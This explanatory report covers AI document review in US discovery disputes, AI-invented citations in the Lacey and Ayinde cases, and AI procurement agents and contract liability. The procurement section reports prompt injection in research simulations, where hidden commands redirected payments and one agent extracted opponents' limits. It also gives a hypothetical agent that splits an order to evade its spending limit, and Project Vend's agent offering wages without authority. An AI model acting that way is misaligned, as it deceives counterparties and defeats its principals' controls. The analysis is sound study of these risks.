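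Human reviewers were an imperfect standard too. The tool and the original reviewers disagreed about at least one issue in 380 documents. The senior lawyers sided fully with the tool on 167 of these, fully with the reviewers on 126, and partly with each on the other 87. Keeling and colleagues conclude that the tool matched attorney reviewers at finding responsive documents, though they publish no recall figure for those reviewers. In their guide, Ahmadia and colleagues cite an experiment published by Relativity in which people found about 55% of the responsive documents and a generative system found 96%. Relativity sells such a system and employs one of the guide's authors, but the result fits older research on how much human reviewers miss.

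### Why privilege errors cost the most

Releasing a privileged document is harder to undo than overlooking a relevant one, which a company can usually hand over later. The opponent may learn what the company's lawyers consider the weakest part of its case. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the company generally keeps the privilege if it took reasonable precautions and acted quickly to correct the mistake. Parties often agree on stronger protection, as those in Cerebras did. The opponent then has to return the document, but its lawyers may already have read it.

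Even a very good review misses some privileged documents. If 2,000 of the 40,000 documents awaiting release are privileged and the review catches 98% of them, the opposing party receives 40 privileged documents.

Privilege is harder for software to recognise than relevance because it depends on who is writing to whom. "Can we sign this?" may be privileged if an employee sends it to the company's lawyer for legal advice, but not if she sends it to a sales manager. Copying in an outside consultant may destroy the privilege.

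Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes an antitrust case with roughly 500,000 documents. Before the tool could start, one of the firm's lawyers spent close to two weeks working out whether each law firm, lawyer and outsider in the files was on the client's side. The tool then flagged potentially privileged documents broadly, and people checked samples and reviewed the doubtful categories more fully. The firm estimates that this cost about 75% less than having contract lawyers read everything. It gives no error rate, so readers can't weigh the saving against the number of privileged documents the review missed.

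A cautious company can also withhold too much. In July 2026 a federal judge in Washington state found that Amazon's privilege review in a monopoly case raised "serious questions" and allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to seek a new one, as Wilts (2026) reports in *Amazon privilege review in FTC case raises 'serious questions,' US judge says*. Excessive withholding can happen with or without AI. The opponent has some chance of noticing it because a party must normally describe the documents it withholds as privileged, usually in a log, though it doesn't have to list those it rejected as non-responsive.

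### What the signature certifies

If a party has a lawyer, a lawyer must sign its response to the opponent's request, whoever read the documents. The contract reviewers, the vendor and the model's developer don't sign. Under Federal Rule 26(g), the lawyer's signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes the response is consistent with the rules and not unreasonable for the case. It doesn't guarantee that she found everything. If she signs in violation of the rule without substantial justification, the court must penalise her, her client or both.

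The reasonable-inquiry rule has never required a lawyer to read every document. But ComplexDiscovery argues that when no person reads most of them, a reasonable inquiry must mean writing the prompt carefully, sampling the results and keeping records of the tests. Quinn Emanuel advises firms to record the exact version of the tool, every version of the prompt, the test results, the lawyers who oversaw the work and the files they excluded. A lawyer who used a text-only tool to review the checklists in the Redgrave study would struggle to call her inquiry reasonable if she never checked how the tool handled them.

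She is in a much stronger position than the analyst who confirmed the importer's blocked payment. She can change the prompt, order a larger sample or refuse to use the tool, so it is fair to hold her responsible. But a court will rarely examine her inquiry unless the opponent gives it a reason to.

### Two rulings in one week

At the start of 2026, courts had not decided whether AI may make the final decision on which documents are responsive to a discovery request, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights*. Schulte v. LinkedIn left that question open in June, although AI was making those decisions in the review in dispute. Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accuse the company of monopolising professional networking. LinkedIn told them it would narrow its files with 25 search strings and use the AI tool aiR on the remaining 204,444 documents. When they asked for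 details, it disclosed that it had used no training set, that aiR was making the "final responsiveness calls", and that people were checking samples of each category (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*).

The subscribers did not object to the AI making those decisions, so the court did not rule on whether AI may make them. Its order also does not bind other courts. The subscribers wanted LinkedIn to drop the search strings, run aiR on the complete files of 19 people, and disclose its elusion estimates, error rate and number of human checkers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order she signed on 30 June, but she ordered the two sides to discuss the strings. According to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), she noted that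 two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes and that the subscribers had not shown the search strings to be too narrow.

On the error figures, the judge applied the rule against "discovery on discovery", meaning inquiries into how an opponent searched. DLA Piper (2026) explains that courts disfavour such inquiries and require the requesting party to show a specific deficiency, but the subscribers had pointed only to the size of the document set. The parties' agreement also required LinkedIn to disclose only that it intended to use TAR, and the judge counted aiR as TAR. The parties had negotiated the agreement in 2023, before they were thinking about AI review, according to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026).

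Two days later, another magistrate judge in the same district reached a different result in FTC v. Uber. The FTC accuses Uber of enrolling customers in a paid subscription without their consent. Uber was using predictive coding, and its reviewers had marked only about 10% of the documents as responsive. The FTC suspected them of reading its requests too narrowly, while Uber replied that its search terms were broad. Judge Thomas Hixson found "no real way to answer that question without data", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the seed set.

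Uber objected that its lawyers' choices were protected work product. The judge answered that documents marked responsive would reveal those choices just as much, so Uber's reasoning would mean nobody ever had to produce anything. He refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because the documents were due in 11 days.

The rulings can be reconciled on their facts. The 10% figure and a low forecast of how many documents Uber would produce gave the FTC a concrete reason for suspicion. The FTC had also complained in March that Uber had produced only 72 documents, and the court ordered Uber to produce more (Atkins (2026), in *Uber Must Fork Over Internal Docs In FTC Subscription Fight*). The LinkedIn subscribers had no comparable evidence, and their own agreement weakened their position.

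The kind of software also affected what each side could ask for. A sample of 300 documents is good at exposing reviewers who read a request too narrowly. If they had wrongly rejected 5% of the documents, the FTC would expect to find 15 in the sample, and even at 1% it would have only a 5% chance of finding none. But the sample tests the people who trained the software, and the FTC could learn little from it about the recall of the finished review.

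LinkedIn had no seed set to sample. The nearest equivalent was its prompt. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat prompts as confidential work product, but courts have yet to decide whether they are. If courts rule that they are, a company that switches from predictive coding to generative review will leave its opponent with less to inspect, even if the review's results improve.

### Finding a gap from the outside

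Under the LinkedIn ruling, a party must identify a specific deficiency before it can obtain the error figures. A party can sometimes do this, for example when an email quotes an earlier message that the company never produced, or when an executive's correspondence stops for three months. ComplexDiscovery recommends looking for missing threads and people, and comparing the production with other sources.

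Documents from other sources can also be used to estimate recall. Suppose the subscribers obtain 120 relevant emails from LinkedIn's business partners, all of which should also be in LinkedIn's files. If LinkedIn produced 100 of them, its estimated recall is about 83%, with a margin of roughly seven points either way, which is about as precise as an estimate from reading 1,500 rejected documents. But the estimate is reliable only if the emails are typical of the other relevant documents, and they probably are not. A memo that never left the company has no outside copy, and internal memos are often the most damaging evidence. If those memos are missing, it is nearly impossible for the subscribers to meet the requirement to identify a deficiency first.

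The best defence of the ruling is that nobody asked companies to publish the error rates of their contract reviewers. Demanding figures only from companies that use AI would discourage what may be the more accurate method, and the parties could then argue over how the company had judged the sample behind each figure. The party whose documents are being searched also has a legitimate interest in keeping irrelevant private documents from an opponent.

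These are good reasons for keeping the rejected documents confidential but weaker ones for withholding the sample results. LinkedIn was already checking samples of each category, so reporting how many documents its staff had read and how many errors they had found would have taken little extra work. Such a duty would not have to be limited to AI. The court in the Rockford case ordered the defendants to sample their null set after an ordinary keyword search. In June 2025, in a different lawsuit, a court let Uber itself audit samples of its opponents' decisions on what was responsive, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

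Disclosing the sample results would reveal a badly flawed review but almost never a particular missing document. A decisive memo among the 800,000 rejected documents has a 0.19% chance of being in a sample of 1,500. The elusion rate also gives that memo the same weight as an irrelevant-looking calendar invitation. Disclosure would help most with systematic failures, such as a prompt that excludes an entire product, as long as the people judging the sample had no part in writing the prompt.

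Parties can agree to all this in advance. In Cerebras, they promised to disclose their prompts and elusion rates, and to report changes to the prompts within three business days (Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*). ACEDS therefore advises lawyers to negotiate for such terms at the start of a case, while they still have leverage. The advice makes sense when two companies each hold millions of documents and fear each other's searches equally. People who sue over a subscription fee have few documents of their own and little to offer in exchange, so they depend much more on what a judge will order.

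## AI research and drafts passed between lawyers

A party can hide a poor document review because its opponent never sees the files it rejected. An invented court case is much easier to catch, since anyone with a legal database can look it up in a minute or two, but it can still pass through several lawyers' hands and reach the judge. Language models produce these inventions, called hallucinations, because they predict likely text, and a made-up case can look as likely as a real one.

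### Lacey v. State Farm, one handover at a time

Jackie Lacey sued her insurer, State Farm, in federal court in California, and they disagreed over which internal documents State Farm could withhold as privileged. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired judge the court appointed as special master to handle the dispute, asked both sides for a further brief. The US District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published his later sanctions order with the lawyers' sworn statements, which give an unusually detailed record of how Lacey's brief passed between lawyers.

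A partner at Ellis George was preparing for another trial and had little time. He used Google's Gemini and two legal AI tools, CoCounsel and Westlaw's, to produce an outline with case citations. He emailed it to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates without saying he had used AI. The associate added his own research and wrote the brief, and Ellis George filed it.

| Handover | What the receiver assumed | What the receiver could have known |
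|---|---|---|
| AI tools to the Ellis George partner | His notes reflected current law | He had read the state bar's guidance on AI errors and could have opened each case |
| Outline to K&L Gates, 9 April | A trusted colleague had checked the citations | Nothing marked them as AI work, but the associate was already using Westlaw and could have looked them up |
| Draft back to Ellis George, 11–13 April | The people drafting the brief had checked it | The partner was the only one who knew that AI had supplied some of the citations |
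| Brief to Wilner, 14 April | The cases were real and helped Lacey | He looked some of them up and could not find one |
| Wilner's query to the lawyers, the same afternoon | Only the two citations he asked about were wrong | One invented case was reason enough to check all 27 |

Nobody had assigned anyone to check the citations. The K&L Gates partner assumed that Ellis George would do so when it finalised the brief, and the Ellis George partner assumed that the drafters already had.

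About nine of the 27 citations were wrong. Two of the cited cases did not exist, and most of the other errors were false quotations or wrong page numbers for real cases. A quick search for each case name would have missed about seven of the errors. Wilner had asked about one non-existent case and one false quotation. The lawyers replaced both within about two hours, and the associate confirmed the new wording and sent an email that did not mention AI. The revised brief still contained about six AI errors, which Wilner considered perhaps the worst part of the affair. When he demanded a sworn explanation, the lawyers checked every citation within three days.

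The Ellis George partner could not tell whether a tool had invented the material or he had copied it wrongly. He had no record of which tool produced which citation.

Wilner struck the briefs and denied Lacey's motion for the documents she wanted, although he wrote that she was clearly not at fault. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, made up of $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's costs. The firms were jointly and severally liable, so State Farm could collect the whole sum from either one. Lacey paid nothing, and Wilner accepted the individual lawyers' apologies and sanctioned none of them.

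### Supervision under the American rules

The ABA's Model Rule 5.1 requires a law firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to set up measures to keep its lawyers within the professional rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows those rules. The supervisor is responsible for the other lawyer's violation if she ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and took no reasonable action. Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for work by people who are not lawyers, including paralegals and outside contractors.

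Under the ABA's 2024 Formal Opinion 512, managers must set clear policies on using generative AI, and supervisors must ensure that lawyers and staff receive training and comply. Before filing anything in court, lawyers must review the citations and correct any errors.

K&L Gates had such a policy. Its lawyers could not access an AI tool until they had completed training on it, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access to any. But the policy covered only the tools the firm's own lawyers used, not research that arrived by email. Rule 5.1 also fits this handover poorly, because nobody at K&L Gates supervised the partner at Ellis George. In its commentary on Rule 1.1, however, the ABA advises lawyers from separate firms to discuss how they will divide responsibility, and in this case one email asking who would check the citations might have been enough.

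K&L Gates argued that it should not be sanctioned because it had neither signed nor filed the brief. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and her firm normally shares responsibility for a violation. Wilner also relied on the court's inherent power to punish conduct "tantamount to bad faith", which does not depend on a signature, so he could sanction K&L Gates for drafting the brief and sending the reassuring email.

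### Barristers, paralegals and a missing spreadsheet entry

In England a solicitor usually runs a case and hires a barrister to write the legal arguments, so drafts routinely pass between separate practices. In the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a charity's law centre had hired a barrister to challenge a London council that had not given a man temporary housing. The barrister cited five cases that did not exist and wrote that the council had to house him, when the statute provided only that it "may".

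The council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases. A paralegal at the law centre repeatedly asked the barrister for copies, but the barrister sent her a draft reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The supervising solicitor told the paralegal to change "I" to "we" and send it. A judge later ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. The judge had reason to think the paralegal had written the email, since it came from her. The internal messages were disclosed only after the client waived privilege. They showed that she had referred every question to the right person and followed instructions, and the High Court then found that she was not at fault in any way. Without the messages, she could have become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for two more senior colleagues.

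The High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when someone else did the research, just as they would check a trainee's work. It also told managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had. The barrister denied knowingly using AI. According to Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025), her conduct met the threshold for contempt, but the court brought no proceedings, partly because she was junior and there were questions about her supervision. In the companion case, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research (Lloyd, *Prompting Misconduct*, 2025).

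The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) deals more directly with support staff. A solicitor's firm had filed an immigration challenge citing four authorities that the judge could not find. The solicitor said that his brother, whom he described first as a trainee and later as a "very junior caseworker", had written the arguments. Another employee had completed the claim form and signed it in the solicitor's name, but the solicitor could not say who. He offered to show the judges a spreadsheet of everyone who had worked on each case, but when they looked, this case was not in it. He also could not say exactly how many other cases his brother had worked on.

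The tribunal referred the solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), the regulator for England and Wales. The tribunal said that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citation through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own work, because the supervisor also fails to help the junior improve. Its claim form now requires a lawyer to confirm that each case exists, that the citation leads to it and that the case supports the argument. An invented quotation could still pass all three checks if it is attributed to a real case that supports the argument.

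### What unauthorised staff may do

Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys raised the question of whether junior staff may do this work at all. The case began as a claim for unpaid legal fees, in which an employee without a practising certificate had signed the particulars of claim (Taylor Wessing, 2026). In 2025 the High Court ruled that an unauthorised person could help a solicitor conduct litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision. Conducting litigation without authorisation was a criminal offence, so the ruling threatened the way many firms used paralegals.

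The Court of Appeal's *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026) reversed that ruling on 31 March 2026. An unauthorised person may perform any litigation task on behalf of an authorised lawyer who supervises the work properly and remains responsible for it. The lawyer will need to approve some tasks in advance, but regular meetings and checks on samples may be enough for routine work. LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026) highlights Lady Justice Andrews' caution that an unauthorised person who is really running the case still commits the offence.

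Mazur was about people rather than software, and a firm that applied the same sampling standard to AI drafts could miss serious errors. If a supervisor had picked five of the 27 citations in the Lacey brief at random, she would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one of the nine errors, but a 66% chance of missing both non-existent cases. A sample can show her that she needs to check everything, but it isn't enough to make a brief safe to file. Checking all 27 citations is also a much smaller job than rereading 800,000 rejected documents.

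### How often courts find invented citations

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 6 May 2026 it had 1,398. The software vendor Vaquill AI reports that the total reached 2,184 on 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

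The database therefore grew by about five cases a day throughout 2026, compared with fewer than two a day in 2025. Some of that growth may come from better reporting, and the database misses every false citation that nobody noticed. Of the 50 newest entries in early May, only 18 concerned lawyers, while 28 concerned people representing themselves. The entries don't systematically record how many people handled a document before it was filed, so they can't show how often an error passed between firms.

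Three of those 18 entries named tools made for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. The tested products date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But a lawyer still can't treat a professional tool's name on an outline as proof that someone has checked the outline.

An error can also pass from the lawyers to the judge. Wilner wrote that the false authorities in Lacey almost ended up in his own order. The Georgia Supreme Court decided Payne v. State in May 2026, and Charlotin attributes the hallucinated material in that case to both the prosecutor and the judge. The Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order, sent the case back and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

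### Law firms that deliver their work through AI

In spring 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, its first purely AI-based law firm. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The system can't propose case law, which prevents the kind of error that discredited the Lacey brief, and it takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

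Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, reports that the SRA authorised a second such firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. LawFairy applies coded immigration rules to questions such as visa eligibility and flags cases that need human judgement. No other jurisdiction had followed the SRA's approach by April.

A lawyer at Garfield checks documents drafted by a language model but rarely changes anything, according to the firm's co-founder, Philip Young. He thinks the human reviewer may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". This is possible, since a reviewer can easily add more errors than she removes when nearly all the drafts are correct. But she could also be making few changes because she has stopped reading closely. Young gave no error rate, and planting known errors among the drafts would help show which explanation is right.

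The SRA's approach settles liability better than accountability. A client has named solicitors and an insurer to claim against, but Sönke Lund, a lawyer interviewed by Thomas, doubts that complaints systems are ready for cases in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. Other law firms can also offer Garfield's service under their own brand, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, which makes the chain longer. Under the reasoning in Ayinde, a solicitor at one of those firms who relied on Garfield's legal research would also have to check it.

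### Whether to sanction the signatory or the firm

The best reason to sanction only the lawyer who signs is that she can always refuse to file. If she knows that nobody else will share the penalty, she has no excuse for assuming that a colleague did the checking. Courts also save time because they don't have to work out, often from privileged emails, who sent which draft to whom. And a firm that trained its lawyers, blocked unapproved tools and had no reason to suspect a colleague at another firm can fairly object to being sanctioned for his shortcut.

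This works well for a lawyer who does her own research and controls her own deadline, but less well for one whose firm hands her a finished brief an hour before it is due. A signature can also be poor evidence of who checked a filing. In the Upper Tribunal case, an unidentified employee had signed for the solicitor. In Lacey, punishing only the signatory would have spared K&L Gates, although its lawyers wrote the brief without checking the outline's citations and told Wilner they had dealt with the problem.

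Firms control staffing, training and the time available for checking, so a penalty on the firm can change how hundreds of lawyers work. Most American states discipline individual lawyers rather than firms, which makes professional discipline there badly suited to changing how firms operate. The SRA can act against both. Courts in either country can order a firm to pay costs, but the sums may be too small to matter. If a lawyer needs ten minutes for each citation and charges $500 an hour, checking the Lacey brief would have cost $2,250, and the firms' penalty would have paid for about 14 such checks. A firm that cared only about the money would skip the check if it expected fewer than one brief in 14 to lead to a penalty of that size. Damage to its reputation and the risk of losing the client's case probably deter it more, but losing the case also harms an innocent client.

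The evidence favours holding the signatory responsible for each citation and the firm responsible for giving her the time and information to check it. If two firms share the work, both should be held responsible if they fail to agree on who checks the citations. These responsibilities don't extend to the companies that sell the AI tools, whose liability depends mainly on their contracts. Courts can enforce this division of responsibility without larger fines. In May 2026, a federal court in Maine responded to false citations in Fuller v. Hyde School by requiring new firm procedures and a certification, according to Charlotin's database. In Lacey, a similar order could have required the two firms to name a citation checker for every joint brief.

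## AI agents that negotiate with suppliers and place orders

When an AI agent buys something for a company, the company may have a contract before any employee reads the terms, whereas a lawyer who receives a bad draft can still refuse to file it. Companies first used these agents for purchases too small for their own buyers to negotiate, and some now let the agents close deals without approval.

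### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose an American hotel group buys 6,000 bath towels from a manufacturer with twelve employees and expects to pay about $5 each. An AI agent negotiates for the group, and a contractor's purchasing centre in another country handles much of the paperwork.

| Step | What the AI agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Checks the request against stock | A housekeeping manager asks for 6,000 towels |
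| Shortlist | Compares suppliers' prices, delivery times and reliability | A buyer at the hotel approves new suppliers |
| Negotiation | Exchanges offers within set limits | The buyer handles exceptions |
| Contract | Fills in the agreed terms | A lawyer reads unusual clauses |
| Order | Creates the order | The purchasing centre releases it |
| Invoice matching | Compares the order, delivery record and invoice | The purchasing centre investigates differences |
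| Payment | Prepares the payment | A finance employee at the hotel releases it |

Other companies divide the work differently, and software vendors want to automate more of it. *AI Is Automating the Job Procurement Was Never Supposed to Have* (Global Supply Chain Council and Lehman, 2026) lists orders, invoice matching, approvals, supplier paperwork and small purchases among the tasks that vendors' products target. One vendor, Procurify, already calls its platform "fully agentic", according to PYMNTS's *Procurify Deploys Fully Agentic Procurement Platform to Eliminate Manual Buying Processes* (2026).

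AI agents that negotiate with suppliers and place orders differ in what they may do without permission. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, or which decisions it is allowed to make, from its autonomy, or how independently it makes them in practice. An agent allowed to spend $50,000 has less autonomy if a buyer checks every offer than an agent allowed to spend only $500 whose offers nobody checks.

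### How the agent bargains

Before the agent contacts anyone, the buyer has to decide what each term is worth. The hotel might allow up to $5.20 a towel, payment 30 to 60 days after delivery, and a total of $50,000. It also needs an exchange rate between price and time. If the hotel borrows at an annual interest rate *r*, a price *p* that it pays after *d* days costs it roughly:

*p*(1 − *rd*/365)

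At 6% interest, paying $5.00 after 60 days costs the hotel about $4.95 in today's money, while paying $4.95 after 30 days costs it about $4.93. The second deal saves the hotel roughly $150 on the whole order. It is also worth about $150 more to the towel maker, which borrows at 18% and so benefits more from being paid sooner. An agent instructed to favor long payment terms for their own sake would push for the first deal and leave both companies worse off.

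The agent then makes offers within these limits and passes anything outside them to a person. Pactum, which sells negotiating agents, says its customers set the thresholds before launch, can vary them by region or category, and get a record of every offer and counteroffer.

Companies differ in how much they let an agent settle. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes a progression from AI that only drafts and advises, to AI that adjusts prices within limits, to AI that closes deals. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Walmart lets its agent settle replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval.

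A vendor may win autonomy for its purchasing agent gradually. 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍* reports on an October 2026 podcast with the chief executive of Lio, which sells such agents. He said that no customer trusts a fully autonomous negotiator on the first day. By his account, a person at first confirms the agent's proposal in every round, and customers later raise its limit from thousands of dollars to tens or even hundreds of thousands. He also said that large companies had not bothered to negotiate purchases below $50,000, so even an imperfect agent carried almost no risk.

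This is true only if the agent cannot leave the company with worse terms than it would otherwise have accepted. That holds when the agent can ask for a discount and change nothing else, but not when it can promise a larger order or a longer notice period in return.

### Walmart's trial and later results

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, 2022) describes a three-month trial of Pactum's chatbot that Walmart's Canadian business began in January 2021. The trial covered equipment and services for Walmart's own use, such as shopping carts and vehicle fleets. Walmart wanted discounts or more time to pay. In return, it could replace its right to end a contract immediately with 30, 60 or 90 days' notice, or offer some suppliers a chance to sell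 more.

Walmart invited about 100 suppliers to negotiate with a chatbot, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them in an average of 11 days. Walmart had needed only 20% to cover its costs. It saved 1.5% on average and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After Walmart improved the scripts and expanded to three more countries, the chatbot reached agreement with 68% of suppliers, and average savings rose to 3%.

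These results show that the chatbot could close deals, but they are weaker evidence of how good the deals were. One of the article's authors ran the project at Walmart. Buyers had chosen suppliers whose terms clearly had room for improvement, and the trial had no comparison group. A short email asking the same suppliers for a discount might have achieved part of the saving.

By 2026 Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were running AI negotiators at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). The newest figures come from the vendor Pactum, which says that more than 50 large companies use its product and that Honeywell has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations, improving its payment terms by 10%. If that means paying suppliers after 55 days instead of 50, a company that borrows at 6% saves about $820 for every million dollars it spends. The saving is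 small, but an agent can negotiate it with thousands of suppliers at little cost.

### Experiments with agents on both sides

Walmart's chatbot negotiated with people. Researchers have also studied what happens when suppliers use agents of their own.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers wanted particular dishes from a restaurant with certain amenities, or particular work from a contractor. If a purchase met every requirement, the agent's score was the value of the customer's need minus the price. Otherwise, the customer lost the whole price. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result.

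The agents did much worse when they had to search for themselves. As the number of search results grew from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, but by only 4% with GPT-4o. Most models contacted few of the extra businesses. When they received three proposals, they accepted the first to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never the third.

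The towel maker, whose owner reads email after the evening shift, might therefore lose the order to a more expensive competitor whose software answers in two seconds. The hotel can easily prevent this by withholding all offers from its agent until a deadline. Newer models may also be better at waiting and comparing offers.

Some businesses in the simulation also tried to cheat by inventing awards, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hiding commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, while hidden commands often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller models. But in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time, so an agent that resists fraud doesn't necessarily compare offers well.

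Negotiating agents can be tricked into giving away secrets too. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for 451 agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over a used table or chair, a rental contract or a job. The agent that captured the most value for itself used prompt injection to make its opponents disclose their bargaining positions. The person who wrote its instructions reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. If the towel maker's agent extracted the hotel's limit of $5.20 this way and then held out for that price, the hotel would pay $1,500 more than at $4.95.

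Friendly agents did well overall because they reached more deals. In the deals they reached, however, they earned fewer points than colder agents, while assertive agents earned more. The best overall agent prepared carefully before each negotiation, reached a deal in 81% of them and still ranked near the top for the value it captured.

The quality of the model may matter more than its instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who couldn't intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version that counted. In two parallel versions, the company randomly gave some people a weaker model. The average price was about $20. For the same item, a seller with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with it paid $2.45 less.

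Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to the price. This seems to conflict with the results of Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, but the competition had hundreds of times more negotiations and could detect much smaller effects.

People with the weaker model rated their deals as just as fair as people with the stronger model did, so a supplier could lose money in the same way for years without suspecting its software. A large buyer can check its agent's performance by comparing thousands of negotiations, but a firm that sells towels to nine customers has too few to compare.

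### When an agent's promise binds the company

Laws on contracts made by software already exist, so Anthropic went too far when it concluded that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make deals for people "simply don't exist yet". Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every American state except New York, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. A 2005 United Nations convention has a similar rule for international contracts in the countries that have joined it.

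These laws establish that a contract can exist without human review, but they don't settle whether the company authorised a particular deal. For human employees, American law recognises two main kinds of authority. An employee has actual authority to do what her employer has told her she may do. She has apparent authority if the employer's own conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe she may act for it, even if the employer has privately forbidden her to. Software has neither, because the law treats it as a tool of the company that uses it. But a court can still ask, as it would for an employee, what the company led the supplier to believe.

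Whether a company is bound by a deal its AI agent had no authority to make depends on what the supplier knew. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent running an office shop began negotiating an hourly wage with an employee who had reported shoplifting, without authority to hire anyone. The employee knew the shop was an experiment and could hardly have relied on the offer. A stranger answering a job advertisement would have had a better claim, because they would not have known this.

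Now suppose the towel maker offers to lower its price from $4.95 to $4.60 if the hotel takes 15,000 towels instead of 6,000. The agent accepts. The total of $69,000 exceeds the agent's $50,000 limit, so it places two orders of $34,500. The hotel's software checks each order separately and approves both. A clerk at the purchasing centre abroad sees two approved orders under the limit and releases them. The towel maker buys cotton and weaves the hotel's logo into every towel. Three weeks later a hotel manager notices and refuses to take more than 6,000.

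The towel maker would probably win. It received official orders through the people the hotel had chosen to send them, and 15,000 towels isn't an unusual quantity for a hotel group. The secret limit doesn't help the hotel. The hotel would have a better defence if it had told suppliers in advance that any purchase above $50,000 needed a named manager's signature, because a supplier that knew this should have wondered why one deal arrived as two orders.

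The hotel could argue that it made a mistake, but the towel maker had no reason to know of one. A court may release a company from a contract that it entered by mistake if the other side had reason to know of the error, as the towel maker would have if the agent had ordered 600,000 towels for 900 rooms. The 1999 model law's special rule on errors doesn't help the hotel either, because it protects a person who makes a slip when dealing with a program that gives no chance to correct it, and here the error came from the hotel's own program.

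If the towel maker sells the 9,000 rejected towels for $2.50 each, it receives $22,500 instead of $41,400. American sales law generally lets it claim the $18,900 difference from the hotel, plus the costs of reselling and minus any expenses it saved. Even if a court found that no contract existed for the extra towels, the towel maker might recover what it spent because it reasonably relied on the order.

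The clerk followed the centre's rules. Her screen didn't show the original request for 6,000 towels or that the two orders belonged together. Revilla and Saenz write that "the company, not the software, is responsible" when an AI tool makes a mistake, and this is right about the hotel's responsibility to the supplier. Whether the hotel can recover the loss from the contractor or the software vendor depends on its contracts with them.

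The result is less certain when both sides use software, because no person on the other side can notice an absurd price. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused trading programs to exchange coins at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades the next day. Singapore's highest court held that the cancellation broke the exchange's contract with the trader who had profited. The court based this on the knowledge of the person who programmed the trader's software, who had not known that such trades could only happen by mistake.

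That test suits a program with fixed rules, but it works less well for a language model whose developer can't foresee most of its offers. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting with a different test. One party could not rely on an action by the other party's automated system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should have known, that. This would let a company escape an obviously absurd order, but it wouldn't help the hotel.

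### Approval and payment separated only on paper

Companies have long required different people to approve a purchase and pay for it. A buyer who invents a supplier then needs someone else's help to get the money out, and the second person may catch honest mistakes. The hotel seems to follow this rule, since its agent approves the order, a contractor's clerk releases it, and a finance employee pays.

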